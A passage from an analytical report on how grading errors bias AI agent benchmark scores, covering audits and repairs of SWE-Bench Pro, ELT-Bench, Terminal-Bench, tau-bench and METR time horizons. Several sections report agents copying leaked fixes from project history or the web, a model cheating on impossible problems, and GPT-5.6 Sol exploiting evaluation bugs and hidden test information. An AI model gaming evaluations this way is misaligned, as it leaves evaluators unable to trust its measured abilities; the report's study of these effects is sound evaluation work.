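Datacurve therefore found that SWE-Bench Pro scores were about 15 points too low on average. If half of the runs passed, 48% of the failures and about 17% of the passes were undeserved.

### How certain the 15 points are

900 independent runs would estimate this bias to within 3.6 points, by the variance formula given earlier. But the runs cover only 30 tasks, and grading errors cluster by task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired version of the benchmark, found that differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether agents passed. If grading errors cluster to the same degree, the 900 runs give about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the 95% interval for the bias is 4 to 27 points too low.

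Grading errors may well cluster more strongly than that, because the tests stay the same while agents' work varies. With a correlation of 0.774, the highest that Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA, the interval would run from 33 points too low to 2 points too high. The direction of the bias is clear only if the correlation is below about 0.6.

These intervals assume that the judge's verdicts were correct, and no human labels confirm this. The estimated net bias is the share of runs that passed the tests minus the share that the judge marked correct, so a lenient judge would produce this result even if the tests were unbiased. But the judge would have to be very lenient. If half of the runs passed and the true success rate was also 50%, it must have accepted at least 31% of the wrong runs.

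The DeepSWE results make it unlikely that the judge was lenient in general. Most models failed most DeepSWE tasks, so a judge that accepted 31% of wrong work would have reported many false fails there, but it reported only 1.1%. It could still have been lenient on SWE-Bench Pro specifically, for example by accepting doubtful work where the instructions were vague. If it had access to the reference solution, it may also have rejected valid patches that took another approach, in which case the tests wrongly failed even more work than it reported.

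Datacurve also had a commercial reason to make SWE-Bench Pro look bad and DeepSWE look good. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, graded all 113 of DeepSWE's reference solutions with the benchmark's own tests. At first they all failed because Kim's machine lacked software that the harness needed. After Kim fixed this, four still failed, even when run alone. The cause could be faulty tasks, unreliable tests or a change in the software environment since Datacurve built the tasks.

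Four broken tasks out of 113 are consistent with Datacurve's low error rates. A random sample of 30 tasks would miss all four about 29% of the time. If the sample included one, that task would account for 3.3% of the runs, and the 1.1% of false fails would mean that agents had solved it in about a third of those runs. But Kim's check does show that Datacurve released DeepSWE without resolving some basic faults, and that its error rates apply to a small sample.

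### Agents that copied the fix

Datacurve's judge had a separate label for runs in which the agent had read the answer. Agents could do this because SWE-Bench Pro supplied each project with its full history, including the later commit that contained the fix. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each used that commit in just over 12% of their runs. Those runs made up about 25% of the passes for Opus 4.6 and 18% for Opus 4.7. The Gemini models used the commit in about 1% of runs, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

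Whether these copied fixes are false passes depends on the standard of correctness. Copied fixes from the two Opus configurations alone account for about 2.4 points of the average score across all ten configurations. The pooled net bias is about −15 points, and it stays negative under either standard. If Datacurve's 8.5% includes copied fixes, counting them as successes changes the bias to about −18 points. If the 8.5% excludes them, counting them as false passes changes it to about −13.

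The choice matters far more for a single model. If a quarter of Opus 4.6's passes were false, that alone would make its score about 12 points too high. But an agent that copies a fix might have been able to write one itself, and other evaluators have tested this by removing the opportunity to copy.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports such a test by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. A language model read the transcripts of all 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-Bench Pro without knowing which had passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent had found the merged fix or the corrected file on the public web, and in 9% it had found the fix in the project's history. Among the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the answer. When Cursor removed the history, blocked most internet access and reran the benchmark, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

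If Opus 4.8 had failed every task on which it copied, it would have scored only about 32%. Roughly three-quarters of the copied passes therefore seem to have been on tasks the agent could do by itself. Similarly, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model passed 351 tasks after copying the reference solution from GitHub, and still passed 237 of them when they blocked GitHub. The other 114 tasks are nearly 16% of the benchmark.

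So a count of copied passes greatly overstates how much copying raises a score. For example, Datacurve classed a quarter of Opus 4.6's passes as copied, yet sealing the environment lowered its score by less than 1 point in Cursor's runs. The model may have been able to solve nearly all of those tasks without copying, or it may have copied less often in Cursor's runs, since Jain notes that how often models copy depends on the prompt.

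The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, also hid the history and blocked GitHub. In its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. This comparison is rough because CAIS and Anthropic used different agent software. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in the same CAIS software and 54.7% in OpenAI's, both below the 57.7% OpenAI had reported.

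Cursor sells its own coding model and runs its own benchmark, so it too gains if people lose faith in SWE-Bench Pro. But its results are easier to believe because the largest drop it reported was for its own model, Composer 2.5, which fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

### Differences between model families

Copying helped some Claude models but not GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. If over-strict tests hurt all models equally, the GPT models' scores were further below their true success rates than the average suggests. Some indirect evidence supports this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the index's other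 tests. The switch raised its index score from 65 to 76, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 73.

A score of 31 could mean that the tests rejected an unusually large share of GPT-5.5's correct work, but SWE-Bench Pro could also have been harder for that agent. Datacurve's audit judged only about 90 runs per configuration, clustered in 30 tasks, so it can't measure such differences between configurations precisely.

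SWE-Bench Pro's instructions told agents not to modify the tests. Datacurve also noticed that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran new tests of their own in only 28% and 18% of their runs on that benchmark, compared with more than 80% on DeepSWE, which had no such instruction. If they wrote worse patches as a result, the score understates how well the agents would do in ordinary work. An audit of the grader would not count this as an error, because failing those patches was correct.

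### OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, after auditing Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews.

In one review, agents built on Codex examined each task several times, inspecting the project's code, running its tests and studying how models had failed. A researcher read their reports and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. In the other review, five software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken.

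Most of the faults lower scores. In a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. But OpenAI also looked for tests with low coverage, which let incomplete work pass. In the agent-assisted review, this was the main fault for 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks. It was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4%, or about 69 tasks.

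Subtracting the tasks with low-coverage tests, which raise scores, leaves about 23% of the benchmark with other faults in the agent-assisted review and about 25% in the engineers' review. The two reviews therefore nearly agree on how many tasks have faults that lower scores. Most of the gap between their totals comes from low-coverage tests.

The benchmark probably has more lax tests than OpenAI found, so OpenAI's figures for low coverage are better read as minimums than as estimates for the whole benchmark. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. Like OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, it was therefore more likely to catch over-strict tests than lax ones, which leave no failure to investigate. The filter also drew on the tests, so it could catch some lax ones, but the agents found fewer than half as many as the engineers did in the same 286 tasks. Neither review examined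 the other 445 tasks.

### Broken tasks that the best model passed

The two reviews' counts of broken tasks refine the earlier estimate that the leading model passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the benchmark. The model scored 80.3%, so it failed about 144 tasks. Even if all of those were broken, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agent-assisted review considered broken, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers did. These minimums are 7.7% and 14.4% of the benchmark.

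Lax tests can't explain all of these passes. Even if the model passed every low-coverage task, at least 26 passes by the agent-assisted count, and 36 by the engineers' count, would be on tasks with some other fault. Guesswork, memory or copying presumably explains those passes, unless OpenAI's reviewers called some fair tasks broken.

This makes the benchmark's apparent progress harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 23.3% was GPT-5's score, the highest in *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark. According to Scale AI's project page, also titled *SWE-Bench Pro*, those runs stopped after 50 turns or $2 per task, which held scores down. Scale AI later ran GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting with a limit of 250 turns and no spending limit, and it scored 36.3%.

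Up to 13 of the 57 points therefore came from looser limits and possibly a higher reasoning setting, rather than from better models. Copying may account for some of the rest, because it raised Opus 4.8's score by 14 points. But a sealed score of 73.0% is about twice GPT-5's 36.3%, so most of the remaining rise looks real.

### What the benchmark's maintainers found

Dan and colleagues work at Scale AI, which maintains the benchmark, and at Reflection AI. Unlike OpenAI, they checked every task both for faults that could raise scores and for faults that could lower them. A language model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, looking for requirements that the instructions omitted and new behaviour that no test checked. Other models reviewed failed runs from four agent setups. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours deciding which of the reported faults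 were real.

In the end, the team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. It sorted these 480 tasks by their main fault.

| Main fault | Tasks | Share of all 731 | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instructions don't state | 141 | 19.3% | Lowers it |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 15 | 2.1% | Lowers it |
| The grading software or environment is faulty | 247 | 33.8% | Lowers it |
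| The tests are insufficient | 34 | 4.7% | Raises it |
| The instructions give away the solution | 22 | 3.0% | Raises it |
| Other | 21 | 2.9% | Unclear |

One discarded task, from a feature-flag tool called Flipt, requires a new cache. The tests check only how the cache handles errors, so a cache that never stores anything passes. In a task from Teleport, which manages access to servers, the environment lacked a program that one test needed. The harness skipped that test and counted it as failed, so no patch could pass.

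The size of the largest category overstates the damage. For 223 of its 247 tasks, the team changed only grading files, often so that the harness would run the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. Runs of all the project's tests sometimes ran out of memory or time, but many must have finished normally. One of the shared faults could also raise scores, because the program that read test results for 47 tasks sometimes left out failures.

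The count of unstated requirements is probably too high as well. Of the 119 tasks repaired because of unstated requirements, 94 were edited in a final pass over the whole benchmark, not because an engineer had upheld a specific complaint. If we leave out the changes from that pass, 79 tasks had faults that lower scores and 55 had faults that raise them. But an earlier round of revisions had already aligned many instructions with their tests, so this narrower count may miss some of the original benchmark's faults.

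### Putting the audits together

The audits agree better than their headline figures suggest.

| Audit | Unit | Faults or errors that lower scores | Faults or errors that raise scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datacurve | Runs | 24% | 8.5% |
| OpenAI, agent-assisted review | Tasks | About 23% | At least 4.1% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Tasks | About 25% | At least 9.4% |
| Dan and colleagues, without grading software | Tasks | 21% | 8% |

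The first row agrees with the others a little more closely than it should, because some patches for faulty tasks are wrong and should fail anyway. Suppose that 24% of tasks have tests that reject every correct patch, and agents write correct patches for 65% of tasks. False fails would then be about 16% of runs, not 24%. With 8.5% false passes, scores would be about 7 points too low instead of 15.

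Faults in the grading software could account for the difference, since OpenAI's categories don't cover them. Datacurve may also have drawn an unlucky sample of tasks or used a judge that was somewhat too lenient. A bias of −7 points is within the interval from −27 to −4. SWE-Bench Pro's score for a mid-2026 model that didn't copy fixes was probably too low by several points, and perhaps by as many as 15.

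For a model that did copy, the errors may have cancelled. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% with access to the fixes and 73.0% without. The first score is 14 points too high only if the second is correct, and the second may be too low because the tests reject some correct work. If just over half of the failures without access were undeserved, the true success rate would be about 87%. This is quite possible, since more than a fifth of the tasks have faults. The original score would then be right on average, even though the agent had looked up most of its answers and the tests would have rejected many of the answers it wrote itself.

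### How a grader's design sets the direction

Many newer benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and the grader's design can determine whether scores are too high or too low. Dücker and colleagues compared four such graders with human judgements. Each grader decided whether an agent's work met a list of criteria. They used the investment-banking tasks described earlier and 396 criteria from 24 personal-productivity tasks, such as managing a calendar and contacting people, in an environment called OpenClaw.

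The graders had access to different evidence. AutoRubric reads the log of the agent's actions but can't open the files the agent produced. Archipelago reads a snapshot of how the files changed, along with text extracted from them. Agent-as-a-Judge follows a fixed procedure to find and read files. Gandalf, which Dücker and colleagues built, is an agent that works in the original environment with read-only access and chooses what to check.

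The paper reports each grader's overall error rate, e, and its F1, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well it detects unmet criteria. If c is the share of all criteria that the grader correctly marks as unmet, then F1 = 2c/(2c + e), so

c = e × F1/[2(1 − F1)].

This separates the two kinds of error. Archipelago had an error rate of 21.8% and an F1 of 0.842 on OpenClaw, which gives c = 58.1%. People had judged 59.6% of the criteria unmet, so Archipelago wrongly accepted the difference, 1.5% of all criteria. The rest of its errors, 20.3% of all criteria, were wrongful rejections. For the other graders, all with the model Gemini 3 Flash, the same calculation gives these results.

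| Grader on OpenClaw | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Net bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archipelago | 1.5% | 20.3% | −19 |
| Gandalf | 3.4% | 1.9% | +1 |
| AutoRubric | 5.8% | 1.8% | +4 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 12.3% | 7.5% | +5 |

Rounding in the published figures could shift AutoRubric's bias by about 1.5 points and Gandalf's by more than 2, so it is uncertain whether Gandalf overstates or understates scores. The contrast between Archipelago and Agent-as-a-Judge is too large to be due to rounding. They graded the same work with the same underlying model and had similar overall error rates, 21.8% and 19.8%, yet one would understate an agent's score by 19 points and the other would overstate it by 5.

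Archipelago is too harsh on OpenClaw probably because many of the criteria concern whether the agent sent a message or created an event, which a snapshot of files may not show. On the banking tasks, where the agent mostly produces documents, Archipelago is only about 2 points too harsh by the same calculation. A grader's bias on one benchmark therefore doesn't reliably predict its bias on another.

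Changing the model inside a grader also affects its accuracy. Gandalf's F1 on the banking tasks ranged from 0.719 to 0.895 across eight models. A grader that is too lenient can have the same F1 as one that is too strict, so a benchmark builder who picks the model with the highest F1 could raise or lower scores without noticing.

Dücker and colleagues observed such a shift when they added general guidance about the field's conventions to Gandalf's instructions. Gandalf then marked criteria as unmet 2.2 percentage points more often (95% interval 1.2 to 3.2). It caught more of the agent's failures but also rejected more good work, with no clear change in F1. A shift of that size would take a grader from 1 point too generous to about 1 point too harsh.

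## Scores before and after repair

An audit produces an error rate, which still has to be converted into an effect on scores. Correcting or removing a benchmark's faults and scoring the same agents again measures that effect directly. If the repairs are right, the old score minus the new one is the net bias those faults caused, counting both false passes and false fails.

No real repair fixes every fault, though. If the repairers looked only for tests that reject good work, scores can only rise, and the rise doesn't show whether other tests still accept bad work.

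### Regrading, rerunning and dropping

The simplest way to compare scores before and after repair is to regrade saved runs with the corrected grader. The agent's work stays the same, so every changed verdict comes from the grader. But regrading can't show what the agent would have done with clearer instructions or a working environment.

Comparing scores before and after a repair requires running the agent again, and its score can change by chance. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, two runs of the same agent can easily differ by two or three points. The repair may also make the task easier or harder than its author intended.

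A third method is to drop the faulty tasks and average the scores on the rest. Dropping a share d of the tasks changes the agent's score by d(q − p), where p is its pass rate on the dropped tasks and q is its pass rate on the rest. The score therefore rises whenever the agent did worse on the dropped tasks than on the rest, whether because the dropped tasks were faulty or because they were hard.

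### ELT-Bench-Verified

ELT-Bench has 100 tasks in which an agent collects data from several sources, loads it into a warehouse and transforms it into specified tables. The tasks require 203 tables in total, and a table passes only if all its columns match the reference. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 46 tables right, or 22.7%.

Zanoli and colleagues examined the 660 mismatched columns in the 81 tasks where this agent produced tables but failed. For each column, a language model searched for a query that would reproduce the reference values, and a data engineer checked the diagnosis. They attributed 218 mismatches (33.0%) to the benchmark and the rest to the agent.

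In 156 of the 218 columns, the script had rejected an equivalent answer. One column was described only as a country's "GNP growth rate". The agent gave the rate as a fraction (0.0441 for Aruba) and the reference gave it as a percentage (4.41), so all 178 values failed. In another 30 columns, the reference was wrong or arbitrary. One was supposed to mark posts by "the most influential user", but its values matched only users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who ranked about 306th. The remaining 32 columns had ambiguous descriptions, which the researchers left unchanged.

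At least one of these faults appeared in 67 of the 81 failed tasks (82.7%). The agent also made mistakes in 55 of those 67 tasks, so only 12 failed purely because of the benchmark.

The researchers loosened the script's comparisons and deleted the 30 unreliable columns. The agent's score rose to 66 tables, or 32.5%.

| Version | Tables passed, of 203 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 | 22.7% |
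| Columns deleted only | 50 | 24.6% |
| Comparisons loosened only | 61 | 30.0% |
| Both | 66 | 32.5% |

Loosening the comparisons allowed 156 more columns to pass but only 15 more tables, because a table still fails if it has one real mistake elsewhere. The share of mismatches that were the benchmark's fault is therefore a poor guide to how many points those faults took off the score.

A second agent, built differently but running the same model, passed 41 tables before the repair and 66 after. The faults had therefore lowered the first agent's score by 9.9 points and the second's by 12.3, and repairing them closed the small gap between the two. The tie is partly a coincidence, since the agents passed different sets of tables.

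The repair could not have lowered either score, because every change either loosened a comparison or removed a requirement, and the costs in the paper suggest that the before and after scores come from the same two runs. The researchers had engineers check 15 columns that the script had accepted, and all 15 were correct. With a sample that small, up to about 20% of accepted columns could still be wrong, though a wrong query will seldom reproduce a whole column of values by chance.

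The repaired score may still be too low. Of 15 columns that both the old and new scripts rejected, the engineers judged at least 7 to be equivalent to the reference. (The paper gives the number as 7 but also reports that the scripts disagreed with the engineers on all 15.)

### ScienceAgentBench-Verified

ScienceAgentBench has 102 tasks in which a model writes a program to analyse scientific data. Tu, Wang and colleagues (*Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, 2026) used language models to compare each task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment. They found 12 faults, which the benchmark's creators confirmed. In one task, the instructions named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. In another, the instructions required drugs to be written as chemical structure codes, but the grading script checked for their names.

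Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026) produced the repaired version in *D3-Gym*. They corrected the instructions for nine tasks and the reference programs or results for three others. Tu and colleagues list five of the resulting score changes, which range from +2.0 to −1.9 points, and interpret the fall as the loss of undeserved credit.

Both ends of that range are easy to misread. The −1.9 is a change in how often a model's program ran and saved its output in at least one of three attempts, whether or not the answer was right, so it is not a change in success rate.

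The +2.0 is the change in the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small model, which with three attempts rose from 11.8% before the repair to 13.8% after it. The first figure is 12 tasks out of 102, but no whole number out of 102 gives 13.8%. Thirteen out of 94 does, and a total of 94 also fits the model's other three results on the repaired version. If the average left out eight tasks, the model solved only one more task than before, and counting those eight as failures would halve the rise to 1.0 point.

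Moussa and colleagues tested 13 configurations of small models, three times each. After repair, the average success rate rose in seven configurations, stayed the same in five and fell by 0.3 points in one. That fall is one fewer success in 306 attempts, so it could easily be chance.

Repairing the instructions raised stronger agents' scores by 1.0 to 2.9 points, or one to three tasks. Correcting the reference programs and results after that made little difference. Twelve faulty tasks could have lowered an agent's score by up to 11.8 points, so most of the faults evidently didn't change the outcome, because the agent either failed the repaired task too or had already passed the faulty one.

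### Terminal-Bench 2.1

A larger repair covered Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the maintainers repaired 28 tasks and released the result as version 2.1. In 57% of those 28 tasks, the instructions and tests disagreed. In 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. In 29%, the task allowed too little memory, time or other resources. Some tasks had more than one fault.

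The researchers ran 19 agents on both versions. The line that best fits the results is

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score,

so an agent that scored 50% would typically rise to about 54%, and one that scored 80% to about 85%. The paper's abstract mentions a rise of more than 10 points, but this must be one of the largest. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code software, for example, finished more than 7 points above the line.

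The two weakest agents, which had scored below 40%, lost accuracy on the repaired version. Buchanan and colleagues point out that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so repairs would do little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks. That explains why these agents didn't gain accuracy. They may have lost it by chance, because they attempted the tasks afresh.

Some of the general rise comes from larger resource limits. Where a limit had been too tight, the maintainers aimed to allow at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and its tests needed. If the original limits were meant to be part of the test, raising them changed the rules rather than correcting the scores.

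### Dropping the faulty tasks

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, dropped faulty tasks instead of repairing them. Their auditor is a language-model agent that inspects a task's instructions, environment and tests, along with any available records of past runs. It rates each fault as major or minor. They had task-level results for five benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2 and DABstep, a set of data-analysis tasks. Dropping every flagged task raised the average score on all five, by 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2 and about 13 on DABstep.

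This could mean that the faults had lowered scores, or only that the flagged tasks were hard. Auditors may also be more likely to flag a task when they see that agents keep failing it.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the auditor was flagging tasks merely because agents had failed them. They compared its flags when it could read past runs with its flags when it saw only the task. With the runs, it also flagged a fair number of tasks that agents had passed, sometimes more than it did without them. If it had merely been reacting to failures, the extra flags should have fallen on failed tasks. The researchers also reviewed 25 of the major faults it had found in SWE-bench Verified and upheld 23.

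These checks are good evidence that many of the faults are real, but they don't show that the flagged tasks would be easier once the faults were fixed. For example, the leading agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% to 90.8% when the flagged tasks were excluded. The published percentages imply that the auditor flagged about 108 of the 500 tasks, and that the agent passed about 40 of those (37%), compared with 91% of the rest. If the flagged tasks would be as easy as the others once repaired, the original score was 11.6 points too low. If they are harder and the agent deserved to fail the ones it failed, the original score was right. If it also didn't deserve its 40 passes, the true success rate was about 71%.

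Terminal-Bench 2 allows a rough test of these readings because other researchers repaired it. Dropping the flagged tasks raised scores by 9.6 points on average, while the repairs typically raised them by 4 or 5. The comparison is loose because the two groups chose different tasks and tested different agents, but it suggests that roughly half of the rise from dropping tasks occurred because those tasks were harder. The rises from dropping tasks are therefore better read as an upper limit on how far the flagged faults lowered scores than as an estimate.

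### Runs that nobody graded

Some faults are in the harness, so reading the tasks won't reveal them. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) compares agents on many benchmarks, including the airline tasks of τ-bench. Nine models attempted those tasks using both Tool-Calling, agent software written for the benchmark, and Generalist, which is general-purpose. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution uses the airline's database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling.

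*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced this gap to how the conversations ended. τ-bench grades a run only after the agent hands the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. Generalist often sent a closing message and quit, and the simulated customer never replied. The harness then recorded a zero without checking the agent's work. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's attempts but only 51% of Generalist's.

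Liu replayed the agents' saved actions and applied the benchmark's own rule to the ungraded attempts. Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. Gains varied by model, with GPT-4.1 gaining 7 points and o4-mini gaining 20.

Most of these new passes were on tasks whose reference solution only looks things up. The benchmark passes any run that leaves the database unchanged on such tasks, which is also why an agent can pass them by doing nothing. Some of the new passes may be undeserved. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist rose by only 5 points, from 28% to 33%, but the agent had made the required change in all 23 of the new passes. The 13-point correction makes the comparison between the two kinds of software fairer, but it probably overstates how much good work the harness had missed.

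Other harness faults have lowered scores. METR found a scoring bug that had understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 16% on HCAST, METR's own collection of software tasks. Missing software packages lowered a score on a cybersecurity benchmark.

### When regrading goes wrong

Regrading can introduce new errors. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, supplies a command for scoring old runs with newer grading code. In some of its telecom runs, the agent worked alone, using tools that normally belong to the customer. The command identifies such runs by the agent's name, and Liu found four files in which that name was slightly different. For these, the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, so the replayed actions that needed them failed. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The command printed warnings about individual actions but still reported a score.

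These collapsed scores are not evidence that the original ones were too high. Liu could isolate the cause because another file, whose agent name the command recognised, kept its original score. A smaller error of the same kind would be much harder to notice, and anyone comparing the original score with the new one could easily mistake it for the effect of a repair.

Saved runs can also be unreliable. When τ-bench's grader replays the reference solution, it adds those actions to the list of the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of HAL's 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the complete correct sequence. An auditor who read only those lists would conclude that the agent had done the work and that the grader had wrongly failed it.

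### Repairs that lowered scores

The clearest case of a repair that lowered scores is also from τ²-bench. Its maintainers changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 saved runs from four models, 77 verdicts changed, some to pass and others to fail. One model lost 7 points, no model gained more than 2.5, and two models swapped places in the ranking. Random variation between runs can't explain these changes, because the same runs were graded both times.

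A later repair to the same benchmark's banking tasks raised scores and lowered none. It moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth on the official leaderboard.

| Repair | Where the faults came to light | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ELT-Bench-Verified | Columns that the script had rejected | +9.9 and +12.3 |
| ScienceAgentBench-Verified | Comparison of each task's parts | +1.0 to +2.9 for stronger agents |
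| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Users' reports, past runs and reference solutions | Typically +4 to +5, but two agents fell |
| HAL, Generalist on airline tasks | Runs that ended without a grade | +13 |
| τ²-bench, airline tasks | Maintainers' revision of the criteria | −7 to +2.5 |

### Why most repairs raise scores

Faults that block agents may be more common. A pass requires the instructions, environment, harness and tests to all work, so a fault in any one of them can fail a correct solution. A fault raises the score only if it lets a wrong solution pass. Harnesses also tend to count missing information as failure, as HAL's did when it recorded a zero for every ungraded run.

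Task writers may add to this imbalance. Tu and colleagues suggest that writers become attached to their own solution and forget to write down choices that seem obvious to them. They cite a review in which experts rechecked 50 tasks from BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. The experts corrected 24 separate problems, 21 of which were details missing from the instructions. In one, the reference analysis took patients' sex into account, but the instructions didn't include this.

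But people also inspect failures more than passes, since developers have a reason to complain when their agent fails unfairly but not when it passes unfairly. The methods of repair have the same bias. Zanoli and colleagues' main audit excluded every column that had matched. Buchanan and colleagues asked their auditing agents to reject bad tests of either kind, but none of the three fault categories they gave the agents clearly covered tests that accept wrong work. The categories were disagreement between instructions and tests (defined by hidden requirements and over-strict tests), outside changes and inadequate environments.

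Blocked tasks are also much easier to detect than lax tests. Anyone can run the reference solution, and if it fails, something is broken. To find a lax test, someone has to invent a wrong solution that passes it or find one among the solutions that already passed. Wang and colleagues list 21 faults behind a set of fixes that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had proposed. Only one, leftover files that let agents cheat, would clearly have raised scores.

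Whether repairs to SWE-bench Verified raised or lowered scores depended on which errors they targeted. Dropping flagged tasks and loosening over-strict tests both raised scores, but the tests that SWE-ABS added to catch undeserved passes lowered them by 14.6 points on average. The repair to CVE-Bench also targeted undeserved passes and lowered scores.

Blocking faults may still be the more common kind. Scale AI's team looked for both kinds on SWE-Bench Pro and found more blocking faults. But the number of repairs that raised scores is weak evidence, because most repairers started from failures or used checks that mainly detect blocked tasks. Applying both the loosened tests and the added tests for SWE-bench Verified to the same saved patches would give better evidence. Reviewers would first have to resolve cases where one set of tests accepts a patch that the other rejects, and these cases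 could well determine whether scores rise or fall overall.

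## Comparisons between weaker and stronger models

Repairing a benchmark shows how its errors affected the models scored both before and after the repair. A stronger model may approach the same tasks quite differently, so errors that lowered a weaker model's score could raise the stronger model's, or the reverse. Both shifts are mathematically possible, and there are plausible arguments for each.

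One argument is that faulty tasks make up a larger share of a model's failures as it solves more of the sound ones. Suppose a benchmark has 90 sound tasks and 10 unsolvable ones. An agent that solves 40% of the sound tasks fails 64 tasks, and 16% of those are unsolvable. An agent that solves 90% of the sound tasks fails only 19, and more than half of those are unsolvable. On this view, scores understate ability by a wider margin as models improve.

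Stronger models may find more shortcuts, as the opposing argument holds, but they also have fewer failures for shortcuts to turn into passes. An agent with a true success rate of 40% would fail 60 runs in 100 without shortcuts, and if shortcuts turn 5% of those failures into passes, its score is 3 points too high. For an agent with a true success rate of 90%, shortcuts would have to turn 30% of failures into passes to add the same 3 points. On a fixed benchmark, overstatement grows only if the share of failures turned into passes rises by a larger factor than the true failure rate falls.

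Overstatement and understatement can arise from the same tasks, since a model has the most to gain from cheating when it can't find a legitimate solution. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems. If a tenth of a benchmark's tasks were unsolvable, a model with a true success rate of 90% would score 81% without cheating. If it passed 37.5% of the unsolvable tasks by cheating, it would score about 85%.

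The amount by which scores are understated must also shrink as they approach 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. A model that fails no tasks can't have been failed unfairly, so that score is either right or too high. The first argument therefore holds only until models start to pass the faulty tasks, as GPT-5.2 did on SWE-bench Verified.

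### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's *time horizon* is the clearest example of a strong model's score depending on how evaluators treat cheating. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model works.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt the work and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs that may involve cheating, and several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. METR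 then fits a curve in which the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods that the task forbids. In some runs, the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

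| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is a reasonable way to measure how much honest work a model delivers but may understate what the model can do. Claude Opus 4.8 seemed able to do most of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks on which it had copied fixes. If the same was true of GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours is too low.

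Counting cheating as success instead overstates the model's ability, because it credits the model with tasks it may have been unable to do. Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on honest runs of similar length. If the model cheated mostly when it was stuck, this also overstates its ability. Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

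The first and last estimates are best read as lower and upper limits, like those Manski and Molinari calculated for infection rates. The lower limit applies if the model could have honestly solved none of the tasks on which it cheated, and the upper limit applies if it could have solved all of them. Even this range doesn't account for sampling error, cheating that reviewers missed, or correct work that graders wrongly failed.

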